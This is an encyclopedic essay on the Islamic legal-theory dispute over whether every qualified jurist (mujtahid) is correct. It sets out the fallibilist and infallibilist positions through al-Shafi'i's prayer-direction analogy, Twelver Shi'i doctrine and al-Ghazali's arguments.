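# Is every mujtahid correct? The dispute over error in Islamic legal reasoning

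## The question and the terms it depends on

Taswib and takhti'a are opposed doctrines in Islamic legal theory (usul al-fiqh), the study of how jurists derive rulings from the sources of the law. The dispute is over whether qualified jurists who disagree about what God's law requires can all be correct. Taswib, or infallibilism, is the view that they can, within limits that its holders (the musawwiba) draw fairly tightly. Takhti'a, or fallibilism, is the view that one answer is correct and that the jurists who reached other answers made a mistake, usually a forgivable one. Those who hold this view are called the mukhatti'a. Al-Shafi'i (d. 820) took up the question in his *Risala*, which *Methodological Implications of al-Ghazali's View on the Truth and Fallacy of Ijtihad* (Jughaim 2020) describes as the first book of legal theory. The Twelver Shi'i jurist Mirza al-Qummi (d. 1816) was still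 working through it a thousand years later, in a discussion presented in *'Is Every Mujtahid Correct?' and the Implications of Holding Incorrect Theological Beliefs* (Anchassi and Gleave 2024).

Marriage law provides an example. Sunni Muslims have four surviving schools of law, each traced to a founding jurist. Jurists of the Hanafi school, which goes back to Abu Hanifa (d. 767), let a sane adult woman contract her own marriage. Jurists of the Shafi'i school, which goes back to al-Shafi'i, require a guardian, normally her father or another male relative, to contract it for her. Suppose a woman of thirty marries before witnesses and her father has no part in it. A Hanafi jurist considers the marriage valid, but a Shafi'i jurist does not. The Shafi'i cites a report in which the Prophet says that there is no marriage without a guardian. The Hanafi cites Qur'anic verses (2:230 and 2:232) in which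 the woman herself is the subject of the verb "to marry". Each knows the other's evidence and still keeps his own view. The question is whether both can be right.

### Rulings, indicators and the jurist's work

The two jurists disagree about a ruling (hukm), the legal status of an act. Jurists usually class acts as obligatory, recommended, permissible, disliked or forbidden. They also class contracts as valid or void, and the guardian case depends on that distinction. An indicator (dalil) is anything that points to a ruling, such as a verse, a report of something the Prophet said or did, or an inference, for example an analogy with a case whose ruling jurists already know.

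Some indicators are conclusive and others establish only a likelihood. Jughaim explains that a text can fall short of conclusiveness because its transmission is doubtful or because its wording may bear more than one meaning. A jurist can question the report about guardians on both grounds. He can doubt the chain of people who passed it on, and he can ask whether "no marriage" means that the marriage is invalid or only that it is unfitting.

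A question is definite (qat'i) if conclusive proof settles it, and probable (zanni) if the proofs give only likelihood. According to IslamOnline's Arabic article *Hal kull mujtahid musib?* ("Is every mujtahid correct?"), a proof can be conclusive without removing all possible doubt, as long as the alternative is too weak for anyone to rely on. A question is probable when the opposite possibility is strong enough that a person would be excused, by reason and custom, for adopting it. For example, whether Muslims must pray daily is a definite question, and whether an adult woman needs a guardian is a probable one.

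Ijtihad is a qualified jurist's work on a question whose answer is probable rather than certain. Al-Amidi (d. 1233), whose definition Namazi quotes in *Ijtihad*, called it a total expenditure of effort in seeking an opinion about a ruling, until the jurist senses that he can do no more. "Opinion" is meant literally. A second Arabic article on IslamOnline, about what follows if a mujtahid turns out on Judgement Day to have been wrong, lists several later theorists who defined the jurist's goal as a *probable* opinion, so nobody who uses their definitions expects certainty. The same article cites a saying attributed to al-Shafi'i that his own view is right but may be wrong, and the other man's view is wrong but may be right.

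A mujtahid is a jurist qualified for this work. He must know Arabic, the Qur'an, the prophetic reports and legal theory. Wael Hallaq, a historian of Islamic law, describes ijtihad as the only means legal theory gave jurists for reaching the judgements God had decreed. He describes the conditions on who could practise it as a way of regulating it. A layperson (muqallid) follows a mujtahid's ruling without weighing the proofs. The bride in the example and her father are most likely laypeople.

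### What both sides accept

Jughaim lists three occasions for ijtihad on a legal question: a text exists but the jurist has not come across it, he knows the text but its meaning is uncertain, or no text addresses the matter and he works from general texts and principles. He takes the dispute to concern the second and third. The theorists' own wording varies. Al-Dabusi, an eleventh-century Hanafi, wrote in his chapter heading of matters "with no text". Al-Juwayni (d. 1085), a Shafi'i jurist and theologian, wrote in one place of matters of probability and in another of cases without texts. The guardian case has texts, but jurists disagree about what they establish, so it belongs to the dispute only on the broader wording, which Jughaim adopts.

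The camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. The doctrine that every mujtahid is correct presupposes a qualified jurist and an answer that the relevant evidence supports, as Dajani (2023) points out in *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct*. He suspects that this is why the theorists framed their question around the jurist instead of the answer. Infallibilism therefore doesn't cover a layperson's guess or a mujtahid who contradicts a conclusive proof. Al-Juwayni also reports agreement that only one party can be right about rational questions and the foundations of creed, although a few early figures dissented.

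Most scholars in both camps also agree that if a jurist's evidence is of a kind that jurists ordinarily accept, he may act on his conclusion, and a person who asks him for a ruling may adopt it. Jughaim infers that the doctrines differ little in practice, and he looks for the real difference in what each implies about legal method.

### Three senses of "correct"

The Arabic word for "correct" here is *musib*, someone who hits the mark, and the answer depends largely on what counts as the mark. A jurist is correct in duty if he searched as hard as he could and acted on the result, as God required. He is correct in reasoning if he drew from the indicators what a competent jurist should draw from them. He is correct in his answer if the ruling he reached is the one God has laid down for the case.

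Al-Shafi'i used the example of prayer to distinguish doing one's duty from finding the right answer. Muslims pray towards the Kaaba, the shrine in Mecca. If two people who do not know where it lies work out different directions, each must pray in the direction he believes to be right. Al-Shafi'i said that neither has erred in what God charged him with, but that one has erred about where the Kaaba is, because it cannot lie in two directions. He treated legal disagreement the same way, in passages that Jughaim quotes at length. He held that the truth with God is one, but that nobody should call a qualified jurist simply wrong for taking a tenable view, since the jurist obeyed God and was right in what God asked of him, which did not include knowledge of the unseen.

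Nearly all fallibilists would agree that by that standard both jurists in the guardian case are correct in duty, but they deny that both answers are correct. An infallibilist such as al-Ghazali (d. 1111), al-Juwayni's student and the doctrine's best-known defender, holds that God had fixed no ruling on the point before the jurists reasoned about it. Once they have reasoned, God's ruling for the Hanafi is that the marriage is valid, and for the Shafi'i that it is void. Al-Ghazali is therefore not claiming that the marriage is valid and void at once. Dajani accordingly asks whether there is a right answer at all where revelation gives no clear answer and leaves room for disagreement. This is clearer than the traditional wording, but it leaves out one group, discussed below, whom al-Ghazali counted as infallibilists although they thought that there was a right answer.

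Correctness in reasoning is harder to classify because it depends on whether the indicators are probable or conclusive. If God's ruling has only a probable indicator, a jurist can reason without fault and still miss it. Some fallibilists held that every ruling has a conclusive indicator. In that case, a jurist who misses the ruling has missed a conclusive indicator that he could have found, so his reasoning was at fault as well as his answer. This helps explain why someone might think him blameworthy. Jughaim finds their claim strange and asks how a theorist can call a proof conclusive when he has not seen it.

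People can use the same slogan in different senses. Abu Hanifa, by one report, told his student Yusuf ibn Khalid al-Samti that "every mujtahid is correct, and the truth with God is one". Al-Dabusi took this as fallibilism. On his reading, a jurist who misses the truth with God is wrong about it but correct as regards his own action, which the law treats as valid just as if he had found the truth. Al-Dabusi contrasted this with a stricter fallibilism, on which the jurist is wrong from beginning to end and even his action does not stand. Suppose the Shafi'is are right about God's ruling on guardians, and a Hanafi mujtahid has married a woman who contracted the marriage herself. His marriage is valid in law on al-Dabusi's view but not on the stricter one.

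### The range of positions

Al-Juwayni divided each camp into moderates and extremists. Al-Ghazali sorted the positions by asking whether God has a specific ruling for the case and whether anything points to it. Together, the two classifications give five main positions.

| Position | What exists before anyone reasons | A jurist who reaches another answer | Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, and error is sinful | God's ruling, with an indicator | errs and sins | Fallibilist |
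| One answer, and error is excused | God's ruling, with an indicator | errs without sin; many add that God rewards his effort | Fallibilist |
| One answer, with no indicator to it | God's ruling, and nothing that points to it | misses it through bad luck | Fallibilist |
| No ruling, but a most fitting one | only the ruling God would have given, had He given one | is correct, though he may miss the most fitting ruling | Infallibilist |
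| No ruling before the jurist's opinion | no ruling for him to match | is correct; God's ruling for him is whatever he finds most probable | Infallibilist |

The theorists who denied any indicator compared God's ruling to buried treasure, which belongs to whoever stumbles on it. Jughaim answers that this is like blindfolding a man and then telling him to look for something. Al-Ghazali records a related worry on the infallibilist side, that a seeker must have something to seek. The idea of a most fitting ruling (al-ashbah) addresses this worry. On this view, God laid down nothing about adult women and guardians in the guardian case, but there is still a fact about what He would have laid down if He had. Al-Juwayni also describes infallibilists who gave up the search because they thought there was nothing to find, and who let the jurist pick whichever side he liked. The moderates required him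 to search and to follow the result.

The group left out of Dajani's question does not fit the table well. They said that God has a specific ruling for the case but requires the jurist only to try to find it, so he is correct whether or not he succeeds. Al-Ghazali called them infallibilists. Jughaim observes that their view overlaps with fallibilism and resembles al-Shafi'i's own, which is why some writers classify them as infallibilists and others as fallibilists. They differ from ordinary fallibilists mainly over whether to use the word "error" when a jurist blamelessly fails to find the ruling.

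### Who held them, and which view was the majority's

IslamOnline traces the saying "every mujtahid is correct" to Ubayd Allah ibn al-Hasan al-Anbari, an eighth-century judge in Basra, who applied it to theology as well as law. The Mu'tazila of Basra, a school of rationalist theologians, adopted it, followed by al-Ash'ari (d. 936), who founded the rival Ash'ari school, and then by the legal theorists, who restricted it to law. Namazi names Abu al-Hudhayl (d. around 850), Abu Ali al-Jubba'i (d. 915 or 916) and his son Abu Hashim (d. 933) among the Mu'tazili infallibilists. The chief Ash'ari infallibilists were al-Baqillani (d. 1013) and al-Ghazali. Al-Ash'ari's own position is uncertain, since al-Baqillani attributed both infallibilism and the opposing doctrine to him.

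Fallibilists came from the same theological schools. According to IslamOnline, Bishr al-Marisi (d. 833) and al-Asamm were Mu'tazilis, and Ibn Furak and Abu Ishaq al-Isfara'ini were Ash'aris. Al-Amidi was a fallibilist, as are the Twelver Shi'i jurists. Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) wrote a treatise against the doctrine that every mujtahid is correct, calling it self-contradictory.

The founders of the Sunni schools are much harder to place, because most of them left no written statement on the question and their followers relied on anecdotes. Jughaim collects the conflicting reports. Malik (d. 795), founder of the Maliki school, said that some of the Prophet's Companions were mistaken and some correct, and most of his followers concluded from this that he was a fallibilist. Al-Baqillani drew the opposite conclusion from another story, in which the caliph al-Mahdi asked Malik to write down his doctrine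 so that it could be imposed on everyone. Malik refused, saying that the Companions had scattered and each region had learned from those who reached it. Al-Baqillani argued that Malik could not have left people to follow what he thought was error, though he could have if he thought the error excusable. Even al-Shafi'i, who did write on the subject, was assigned to both sides. Namazi retells a story in which the twelfth-century Hanafi al-Kasani raised his whip against a fellow Hanafi for insisting that Abu Hanifa had thought every mujtahid correct.

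Modern accounts disagree on which doctrine most Sunnis held. Dajani says that the majority of scholars believed in one correct answer in the sight of God, while Namazi says that a majority of Sunni scholars were infallibilists. The answer depends partly on which scholars are counted and where they lived. Jughaim describes infallibilism as the view of many theologians, and fallibilism as the view attributed to the jurists and some Ash'ari theologians. In his foreword to Zysow's *The Economy of Certainty* (2013), Robert Gleave writes that fallibilism was stronger in solidly Hanafi Central Asia, while infallibilism survived in regions where the schools were more mixed. He doubts that Zysow meant this as a social explanation of why one doctrine won. The slogan "every mujtahid is correct" has also misled modern researchers. Ibn Arabi, al-Suyuti and al-Sha'rani all invoked it to argue that there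 is often more than one right way to do a thing, and researchers took them for infallibilists, but Dajani says that not all of them were.

For the jurists, Dajani's verdict looks safer than Namazi's. Al-Dabusi claimed that the Hanafi scholars were fallibilists. Al-Baji, an eleventh-century Maliki, claimed that most of Malik's followers were too, and reported that every Shafi'i he had met said the same. Both men were fallibilists and had a reason to count others on their side, but they were describing schools they knew. In the note to his own claim, Namazi names four infallibilists, all theologians and three of them Mu'tazilis. A count limited to theologians before about 1100 might well support him.

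## Fallibilism, the view that one answer is right and honest error is excused

Fallibilists hold that God has a ruling on every case before any jurist looks into it. A qualified jurist must follow the indicators to that ruling as far as he can, but God does not require him to find it.

Al-Shafi'i (2015) gives an early statement of the theory in *The Epistle on Legal Theory*, the English translation of his *Risala*. He argues that for everything that befalls a Muslim, there is either a binding rule or something that points to the correct answer. Where there is no rule, the jurist looks for the answer by analogy. When the new case plainly falls under the reason for a known ruling, analogy gives everyone the same answer. For instance, if God forbids a little of something, He also forbids a lot of it. Qualified people come to disagree when the new case resembles several known cases and the jurist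 has to decide which it resembles most.

Al-Shafi'i gives the example of a pilgrim who deliberately kills game. The Qur'an (5:95) requires him to offer "the like" of the animal from his livestock, as two just men decide. The Companions matched the hyena with the ram, the gazelle with the goat, and the jerboa, a small hopping rodent, with the young goat. Al-Shafi'i concedes that a jerboa's body is not like a young goat's, but a young goat was the nearest match. He is sure that the Companions were comparing bodies and not prices, because their rulings stayed the same while prices vary with place and time. God left the decision to human judges, but on this account the resemblance they were judging already existed.

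Al-Shafi'i says that a jurist searching for the right answer should listen to people who disagree with him, because they may remind him of something he has missed. The jurist must be honest with himself about where his opinions come from, and he must not be more uneasy about his own view than about the opposite one. IslamOnline's article about Judgement Day explains that his duty is only to search, because jurists cannot reach God's ruling on every question and God does not impose what people are unable to do. A jurist who finds one conclusion stronger than the rest must act only on that one.

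### Facing a Mecca that one cannot see

Al-Shafi'i develops the theory through the example of the direction of prayer. Worshippers inside the Sacred Mosque in Mecca must face the Kaaba, and because they can see it, they know whether they are doing so. A distant traveller must also face it but cannot see it. He has to work out the direction from signs such as the stars, the winds, the mountains, and the places where the sun rises and sets, and he has no right to face whichever way he thinks best without them.

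Al-Shafi'i then imagines that he and the questioner are scholars traveling together who point in opposite directions for Mecca. The questioner agrees that neither has to follow the other. He rejects waiting for certainty, because they would never pray, and he rejects dropping the duty to face Mecca, because they could then pray in any direction. This leaves him with two possibilities. Either each man owes only the direction that seems right to him, or each also owes the true direction but God absolves him if he misses it. Al-Shafi'i does not make him choose. Both answers distinguish what seems right from what is right, a distinction the questioner had refused to allow in legal disagreement. Al-Shafi'i adds that both men might be wrong about the direction.

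The questioner concedes the point but insists on calling the result an "excused mistake". Al-Shafi'i thinks this description is too weak. The Prophet promised one reward to a jurist who errs, and al-Shafi'i argues that nobody earns a reward for something he was not allowed to do. If God had merely overlooked the mistake, the jurist could hope for forgiveness at most. Al-Shafi'i concludes from the reward that the jurist did exactly what God had charged him with, and so he is willing to call the same act correct in one sense and mistaken in another.

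The hadith critic Ibn al-Qattan al-Fasi (d. 1231) discusses a report of such a case in *Bayan al-wahm*. Darkness overtook a party that the Prophet had sent out. Some of the men were sure that Mecca lay to the north and others that it lay to the south, so each group prayed in its chosen direction and marked it with lines on the ground. In the morning they saw that none of the lines pointed towards Mecca. They asked the Prophet about it on their return. He was silent, and God revealed the verse "wherever you turn, there is the face of God" (2:115). Ibn al-Qattan points out that this version lacks the words "he did not order us to repeat it", which would have settled whether the men had to pray again.

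### Repeating the prayer

If the traveller did everything God required, it is not obvious why he should have to pray again when he learns that he faced the wrong way. Fallibilists disagree about whether he must.

In the Shafi'i school the answer depends on how he finds out. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, a Malaysian religious authority, sets out several cases. Someone who made no effort to find the direction must make up the prayer. Someone who works out one direction for his first prayer and a different one for his next does not have to make up either. He also does not have to make up the earlier prayer if a trustworthy person tells him he was wrong and he agrees, though he must use the new direction from then on.

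Certain knowledge of an error is treated differently from a new estimate. Azzam's *Qibla*, an online answer on Shafi'i law, deals with someone who had prayed for six years by his best estimate, then bought a compass and found that he was about thirty degrees off. The questioner understands the school's rule to be that the prayers are invalid once a person knows for certain that he faced the wrong way, and asks whether a compass can make anyone certain. The distinction is sensible because a second estimate is still an estimate and gives no obvious reason to overturn the first, while certain knowledge does.

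Hanafi jurists generally do not make someone who prayed in the wrong direction repeat the prayer, even when he is certain of the mistake, on the ground that he could do no more than face the direction he had worked out. Twelver jurists consider how far off he was and when he found out. *Kitab al-salat*, a Twelver treatise on prayer, includes a report about someone who discovers the mistake while praying. If he is facing somewhere between east and west, which for people north of Mecca means roughly southward, he turns to the right direction and carries on. If he has his back to Mecca, he breaks off, turns round and starts again. If he finds out afterwards, the ruling in *Kitab al-salat* also depends on whether the time for that prayer has run out.

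All these jurists agree that the Kaaba was in one place throughout, but they disagree about whether someone who honestly faced the wrong way must pray again in the right direction. Fallibilism alone does not settle this. Under the Shafi'i rule, the true direction matters in practice, because a worshipper who thought he had fulfilled his duty may have to repeat the prayer. This would seldom happen in law, because a jurist cannot check his answer to a probable question the way a worshipper can check his direction with a compass.

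### Why some fallibilists made error a sin

Later theorists ascribe the strictest form of fallibilism to Bishr al-Marisi, al-Asamm and Ibn 'Ulayya, jurists of the late eighth and early ninth centuries. These three held that every ruling has a conclusive indicator, so a jurist who misses it sins. By al-Ghazali's account, they could say this because they kept probable evidence out of the law. They rejected analogy and reports from individual transmitters, and they presumed that an act carried no obligation or prohibition unless a conclusive text imposed one. On the guardian question, they would ask whether any conclusive text requires an adult woman to have a guardian. If none did, they would conclude with certainty that she needs no guardian.

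This is consistent, but it discards most of the evidence that jurists use. The strict view also implies that a jurist who gives one ruling this year and the opposite ruling next year has sinned at least once, however careful he was, because one of the two rulings must be wrong.

Infallibilists argued that fallibilism would make a mistaken scholar a sinner. Al-Hammad (2024), in *The Principle of Whether Every Independent Reasoning Jurist is Correct*, sets out their argument and the reply by al-Khatib al-Baghdadi (d. 1071), a Shafi'i hadith scholar. If God had fixed one ruling, set up an indicator for it and charged scholars with finding it, the infallibilists said, whoever found it would know that he had found it. He could be certain that his opponent was wrong, and the opponent would be a sinner, like someone who goes wrong about God's attributes. Since nobody treats legal opponents this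 way, they concluded that there cannot be one fixed ruling.

Al-Khatib accepted that a jurist can know that he is right and his opponent wrong, because one side has features that mark it as stronger. But he denied that the opponent sins. He reasoned that we can know what God will punish only through revelation, and according to revelation God pardons the mistaken jurist and rewards his intention.

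The second half of al-Khatib's answer is better than the first. He thought one mark of the stronger side was the number of established cases that support it, but by his own description these produce probability. A jurist who has only that kind of support is entitled to think only that his opponent is probably wrong. Al-Khatib did not need the stronger claim, because error can be separated from sin without it. Al-Hammad sides with the fallibilists and sees no basis for calling a jurist sinful if he erred without negligence.

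### Probable indicators, buried treasure and the Hanafi formula

On the standard view, God's ruling has an indicator, but often only a probable one. This fits the evidence jurists have. For example, the report about marriage guardians supports requiring a guardian but doesn't settle the matter.

The weak point of this view is the idea of an "indicator". If two competent jurists study the same report and one concludes that a marriage is void and the other that it is valid, it is fair to ask in what sense the report pointed to God's ruling. Some fallibilists decided that nothing points to it, the buried-treasure view described above. Like other fallibilists, they could still say that God rewards an unlucky jurist for his effort.

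Al-Shafi'i would have rejected the idea that nothing guides the jurist's search. He says that legal interpretation is always a search for a hidden object by means of indications, and he compares a jurist who gives opinions without them to someone who prices a slave without knowing the market. Luck plays some part on the standard view too, since a jurist may never meet the one person who could have told him the relevant report, but searching harder still makes success more likely. If there are no indications, searching harder doesn't help, and it is hard to explain why God would require jurists to search at all.

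The Hanafis had their own formula, that a jurist is right in his effort but may be wrong in his result. It goes back to the saying of Abu Hanifa that al-Dabusi interpreted: "every mujtahid is correct, and the truth with God is one". Al-Hammad reports that al-Khatib had heard another version, in which Abu Hanifa said "every mujtahid is correct" and then added that the truth is whatever the mujtahid finds most likely. That version would make Abu Hanifa an infallibilist, but Al-Hammad still gives fallibilism as the considered position of the Hanafi school.

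The formula is close in substance to what al-Shafi'i says about the travellers. The Hanafi rule on prayer fits al-Dabusi's reading of the formula, since the worshipper was wrong about the direction of Mecca but his prayer still counts.

### Actual and apparent rules in Twelver Shi'ism

Twelver Shi'is believe that a line of infallible Imams inherited the Prophet's authority to teach the law, and that the twelfth Imam has been in hiding since the ninth century. Their jurists have consistently been fallibilists, but for several centuries most of their legal theorists rejected ijtihad itself. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *EJTEHĀD*, they did so because they thought the certainty of Shi'i law made Shi'ism superior. Sunni mujtahids issued conflicting rules, and Sunni theologians justified the conflict by calling every mujtahid correct. The Twelvers answered that every question had one correct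 answer and that they had preserved the Imams' teaching intact. They could not keep making that claim if they let probable opinion into their own law.

Like the strict Sunni fallibilists, they therefore had to set a high standard for evidence. Ibn Qiba (d. before 931) rejected reports transmitted by too few people to be certain, as did al-Sharif al-Murtada (d. 1044), who was scathing about Shi'is who collected reports uncritically. One early jurist, Ibn al-Junayd (d. 991), argued that ijtihad was compatible with Shi'i teaching and even used analogy, for which al-Murtada condemned him.

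This position was difficult to maintain. Al-Murtada's own student al-Tusi (d. 1067) accepted narrowly transmitted reports if they were Shi'i, but denied that he was accepting ijtihad. In the thirteenth century Ibn Tawus (d. 1266) said that Shi'i jurists, including al-Murtada, had been relying on such reports all along. Al-'Allama al-Hilli (d. 1325) worked out a full theory of ijtihad, drawing openly on Sunni textbooks, but his polemical writings still presented Twelver law as free of ijtihad. Astarabadi (d. 1623) attacked the borrowing and argued that the Imams' reports, taken with their circumstances, give moral certainty. Bihbihani (d. 1792) replied, in what became the classic response, that certainty has been generally unavailable since the Imam went into hiding, and that qualified jurists have to work with probability.

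The Twelvers kept their fallibilism by distinguishing actual rules from apparent ones. God has laid down an actual rule for every possible question. The hidden Imam knows them all, but jurists cannot establish most of them. An apparent rule, or "ostensible" rule in Encyclopaedia Iranica, is what a jurist arrives at by ijtihad. Whether or not it matches the actual rule, it is valid in practice, and the jurist and the laypeople who have chosen him as their guide must follow it.

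A cautious person can sometimes avoid the risk of a mismatch by doing whatever satisfies every credible view. Ibn al-Barraj (d. 1088) treats the direction of prayer similarly in his law book *al-Muhadhdhab*. If nobody in a group has any idea where Mecca lies, they pray in each of four directions if they can. If they have worked out different directions, none of them may pray behind another. Although he was one of the Twelvers who rejected ijtihad in law, he used the word for working out the direction of prayer.

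It is harder to explain what good it does to follow an apparent rule that differs from the actual one. Suppose God requires the ordinary noon prayer on Fridays, but the best available report leads a jurist to perform the Friday congregational prayer instead. God had some purpose in requiring the noon prayer, and the jurist's obedience does not achieve it. Later theorists associate Ibn Qiba with the general worry that if God tells people to rely on probable reports, He will sometimes lead them to treat a forbidden thing as permitted.

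Murtada al-Ansari (d. 1864) answered that relying on an authorised report has a benefit of its own, which makes up for whatever a person loses if the report is wrong. If he discovers the mistake while there is still time for the noon prayer, he must still perform it and has lost only the merit of praying early. If he never discovers the mistake, the benefit covers the whole loss. Al-Akhund al-Khurasani (d. 1911) made the weaker claim that a report's authority means a person has no excuse for ignoring it if it is right, and is excused for following it if it is wrong.

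Al-Ansari's answer brings him close to infallibilism. If following the wrong rule does people as much good as following the right one, it seems to matter little which rule is right. He avoids this by limiting the compensation to what people have actually lost, so that the actual duty still applies once they discover it. Al-Khurasani stays further from infallibilism, but he has to accept that some people lose something by obeying. That is easier to accept if trusting reliable reports leads to the actual rule more often than any other method available to them.

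### Whether the jurist's conclusion is God's ruling for him

The main objection to fallibilism starts from a claim that fallibilists themselves make, that a jurist must act on his conclusion. God requires the Hanafi in the guardian case to treat the marriage as valid. But a ruling just is what God requires of someone, so God's ruling for the Hanafi is that the marriage is valid, and by the same reasoning His ruling for the Shafi'i is that it is void. There seems to be no further ruling that one of them could have missed.

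Fallibilists reply that God has given two instructions. The first settles whether the marriage needs a guardian. The second requires the jurist to act on the conclusion that his evidence best supports. The objector infers that, because the jurist must act on this conclusion, it must be God's ruling on the marriage. This does not follow, because the second instruction is meant for cases where the jurist cannot tell what God's ruling is, and he can obey it fully even when his conclusion differs from that ruling.

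Al-Shafi'i gives his questioner an example from the law of slavery, which allowed a man to have sexual relations with a woman he owned. A man buys a slave, has children with her, and later learns that she is his sister. Al-Shafi'i asks whether one woman could be both lawful and unlawful to him when neither had done anything to change the situation. The questioner replies that she had been his sister the whole time, but was lawful to him in appearance until he found out. He adds that others would say the man sinned and God lifted the sin. Al-Shafi'i leaves it to God which answer is true, since both distinguish the apparent ruling from the true state of affairs. He makes the same point about a man who seems to be a good Muslim but has secretly abandoned Islam. People who know only how he appears must let him marry and inherit, while those who know the truth must not.

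These examples defeat the inference from B to R, but they do not show that R exists in every legal case. Each example contains a fact that existed before anyone judged it. The woman was the man's sister whatever anyone believed, the Kaaba has a location, and the man either had or had not abandoned Islam. An infallibilist can accept all of this and still deny that there is any such fact about guardians, beyond what the texts give jurists reason to think. Comparing the ruling on guardians with the Kaaba assumes the point in dispute, that the ruling exists before jurists look for it.

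Fallibilists have other reasons for thinking that only one answer is right. *İctihadda Hata-İsabet tartışması*, a Turkish thesis on the tenth-century Hanafi theorist al-Jassas, offers a modest one. It concludes that fallibilism and infallibilism lead to the same result in practice and that nobody has to choose between them, but that a single correct answer is easier to reconcile with what the other Islamic disciplines assume. That may be true, but it will not persuade an infallibilist who thinks that law differs from those disciplines. He can ask what it would mean for God to have ruled that a marriage is void if He requires the Hanafi to treat it as valid and will never hold him to any other ruling.

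## Infallibilism, the view that every qualified jurist is right

Infallibilists say there was no ruling for the jurists in the guardian case to miss. Al-Ghazali defends this view at length in *al-Mustasfa*, a late treatise on legal theory. Ebrahim Moosa, writing in Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky's *Islamic Legal Thought* (2013), finds a lifelong pursuit of certainty in al-Ghazali, and certainty matters in his legal theory too. A jurist who studies the evidence about guardians may never be certain what it establishes, but he can be certain that God wants him to act on the opinion he reaches. Al-Ghazali argues that there is no ruling beyond this instruction.

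### A ruling as something God tells a person

Al-Ghazali defines a ruling as God's address to a person, and he takes the definition literally. In passages that Jughaim quotes, he says that people know God's address by hearing it from the Prophet, or by conclusive evidence from something the Prophet did or let pass in silence. Where they have neither, God has not addressed them. His argument runs as follows:

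1. A ruling is God's address to a person.
2. God has not addressed someone who neither hears the address nor has a conclusive indicator of it.
3. On a probable question there is no conclusive indicator.
4. So on a probable question there is no ruling until the jurist forms an opinion.
5. God requires a jurist to act on the opinion he finds most likely.
6. So once the jurist has formed his opinion, God's ruling for him is to act on it.

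One of al-Ghazali's examples is nabidh, a drink of steeped dates or raisins that can ferment. The Qur'an forbids wine, and jurists disagreed about whether a small amount of nabidh is unlawful too. Al-Ghazali imagines God answering that He forbids it to anyone who thinks He banned small amounts of wine because they lead to large ones, and allows it to anyone who thinks He banned wine because it is wine. Al-Ghazali says God has no ruling on the matter until a person has formed one of these opinions.

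Al-Ghazali also argues from blame. He defines an obligation as something that exposes a person to punishment and blame if he leaves it undone. Some fallibilists say that God commanded the jurist to find the right answer but excuses him when he fails. Al-Ghazali replies that a duty a person can neglect without blame is not a duty. He adds that God could not have imposed such a duty, since nobody can be sure of finding an answer that has no conclusive indicator. He concludes that error and sin always go together, so a careful jurist, who does not sin on a probable question, does not err on it either.

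Al-Ghazali agrees with strict fallibilists, such as Bishr al-Marisi, that a jurist who errs also sins. They were sure that jurists err, so they concluded that jurists sin. Al-Ghazali concluded that careful jurists do not err, because he was sure that they do not sin. His argument works against anyone who says that God commands jurists to find the answer. It doesn't work against al-Shafi'i, who said that God commands them only to search and to act on the result. To refute him, al-Ghazali needs the argument about God's address.

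### Commands that have not arrived

Al-Ghazali uses two cases from the Prophet's lifetime to support the idea that an address binds only the people it reaches. Muslims first prayed towards Jerusalem, and when God changed the direction to the Kaaba, people in other mosques went on facing Jerusalem until someone told them. Al-Ghazali denies that they were mistaken in the proper sense. He says the same of the Companion Ibn 'Umar, who leased out farmland for a share of the crop and saw no harm in it until Rafi' ibn Khadij told him that the Prophet had forbidden it. Al-Ghazali argues that if a person isn't mistaken when he acts against a text he has never heard, he can't be mistaken where no text exists.

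Jughaim objects that the worshippers were not practising ijtihad, because they were following a rule they knew and nobody had told them that God had replaced it. He also doubts the farming example. In some reports the Companions did know what the Prophet had said about leasing land but took it as advice. Ibn 'Abbas, for instance, said that the Prophet had not forbidden the practice and had only said it was better to lend the land to one's brother for free. Rafi' himself described leases in which the landlord kept the crop from one part of the field, so either side could end up with nothing. Several early jurists thought the ban covered only these leases.

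Jughaim is right that the worshippers were not practising ijtihad, but al-Ghazali can still use their example to show that people have no duty to obey an order before it reaches them. His next step is less justified, because al-Shafi'i would agree that the worshippers had done their duty but add that God had still changed the direction. Al-Ghazali partly accepts this. He allows that an undelivered text is potentially a ruling, one that will bind a person when it reaches him, and objects only to calling it that person's ruling before then. Where no text exists, nothing is waiting to be delivered, and the dispute is over whether God has a ruling anyway.

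### The stipends of Abu Bakr and 'Umar

Step 2 is the least secure part of the argument, because people often receive instructions through unreliable channels. A servant who gets a garbled message from his master has good reason to try to work out what the master meant, and he may get it wrong. Al-Ghazali has to explain why a probable indicator cannot convey God's address in the same imperfect way.

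Al-Ghazali explains this by arguing that a probable indicator, which he calls a sign, is not evidence in its own right. The same sign convinces one person and not another, depending on their temperament and what they have studied. A gentle, tolerant jurist leans towards making things easy for people, while one who cares most about public order leans towards firm limits. When jurists call a sign "evidence", they are speaking loosely about what their own minds incline to, and al-Ghazali thinks the fallibilists' whole mistake comes from forgetting this.

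Al-Ghazali illustrates the point with the first two caliphs, who disagreed about how to pay public stipends. Abu Bakr paid everyone equally, while 'Umar paid more to people of greater merit and to earlier converts. In al-Ghazali's account, Abu Bakr was thinking of the next world, where God would reward the early converts, so everyone could receive the same in this one. 'Umar thought more about government and wanted to give people a motive to do good. Each man understood the other's reason, but it did not make the other's ruling seem likely to him, so al-Ghazali says it was not evidence for him.

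The example shows that two intelligent people can understand the same consideration and disagree about how much it matters. Al-Ghazali also needs it to show that neither was mistaken, but it doesn't rule out that 'Umar overrated incentives or Abu Bakr underrated them. The case is also a favorable one for him. In a footnote apparently about the stipends, Jughaim classes the question as worldly administration, where people differ over what is beneficial, and not as one with a probable indicator in the law. The report about marriage guardians is less favorable, because its transmitters either passed it on accurately or did not, and if the Prophet said it, he meant something by it.

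Al-Ghazali's requirements for a mujtahid fit badly with his claim that probable evidence has no strength apart from its effect on a particular mind. In the chapter of *al-Mustasfa* that Abdullah bin Hamid Ali translated as *Al-Ghazālī on the Essentials of Interpretative Autonomy (Ijtihād)*, al-Ghazali requires the jurist to put more authoritative sources ahead of less authoritative ones, and to tell sound reports from corrupt ones. It would be odd to demand this if the claim were true. He could answer that the rules for ranking evidence are conclusive, and that temperament settles only what they leave open. This is easier to believe than his original claim, but he would then have to concede that a jurist can weigh probable evidence well or badly.

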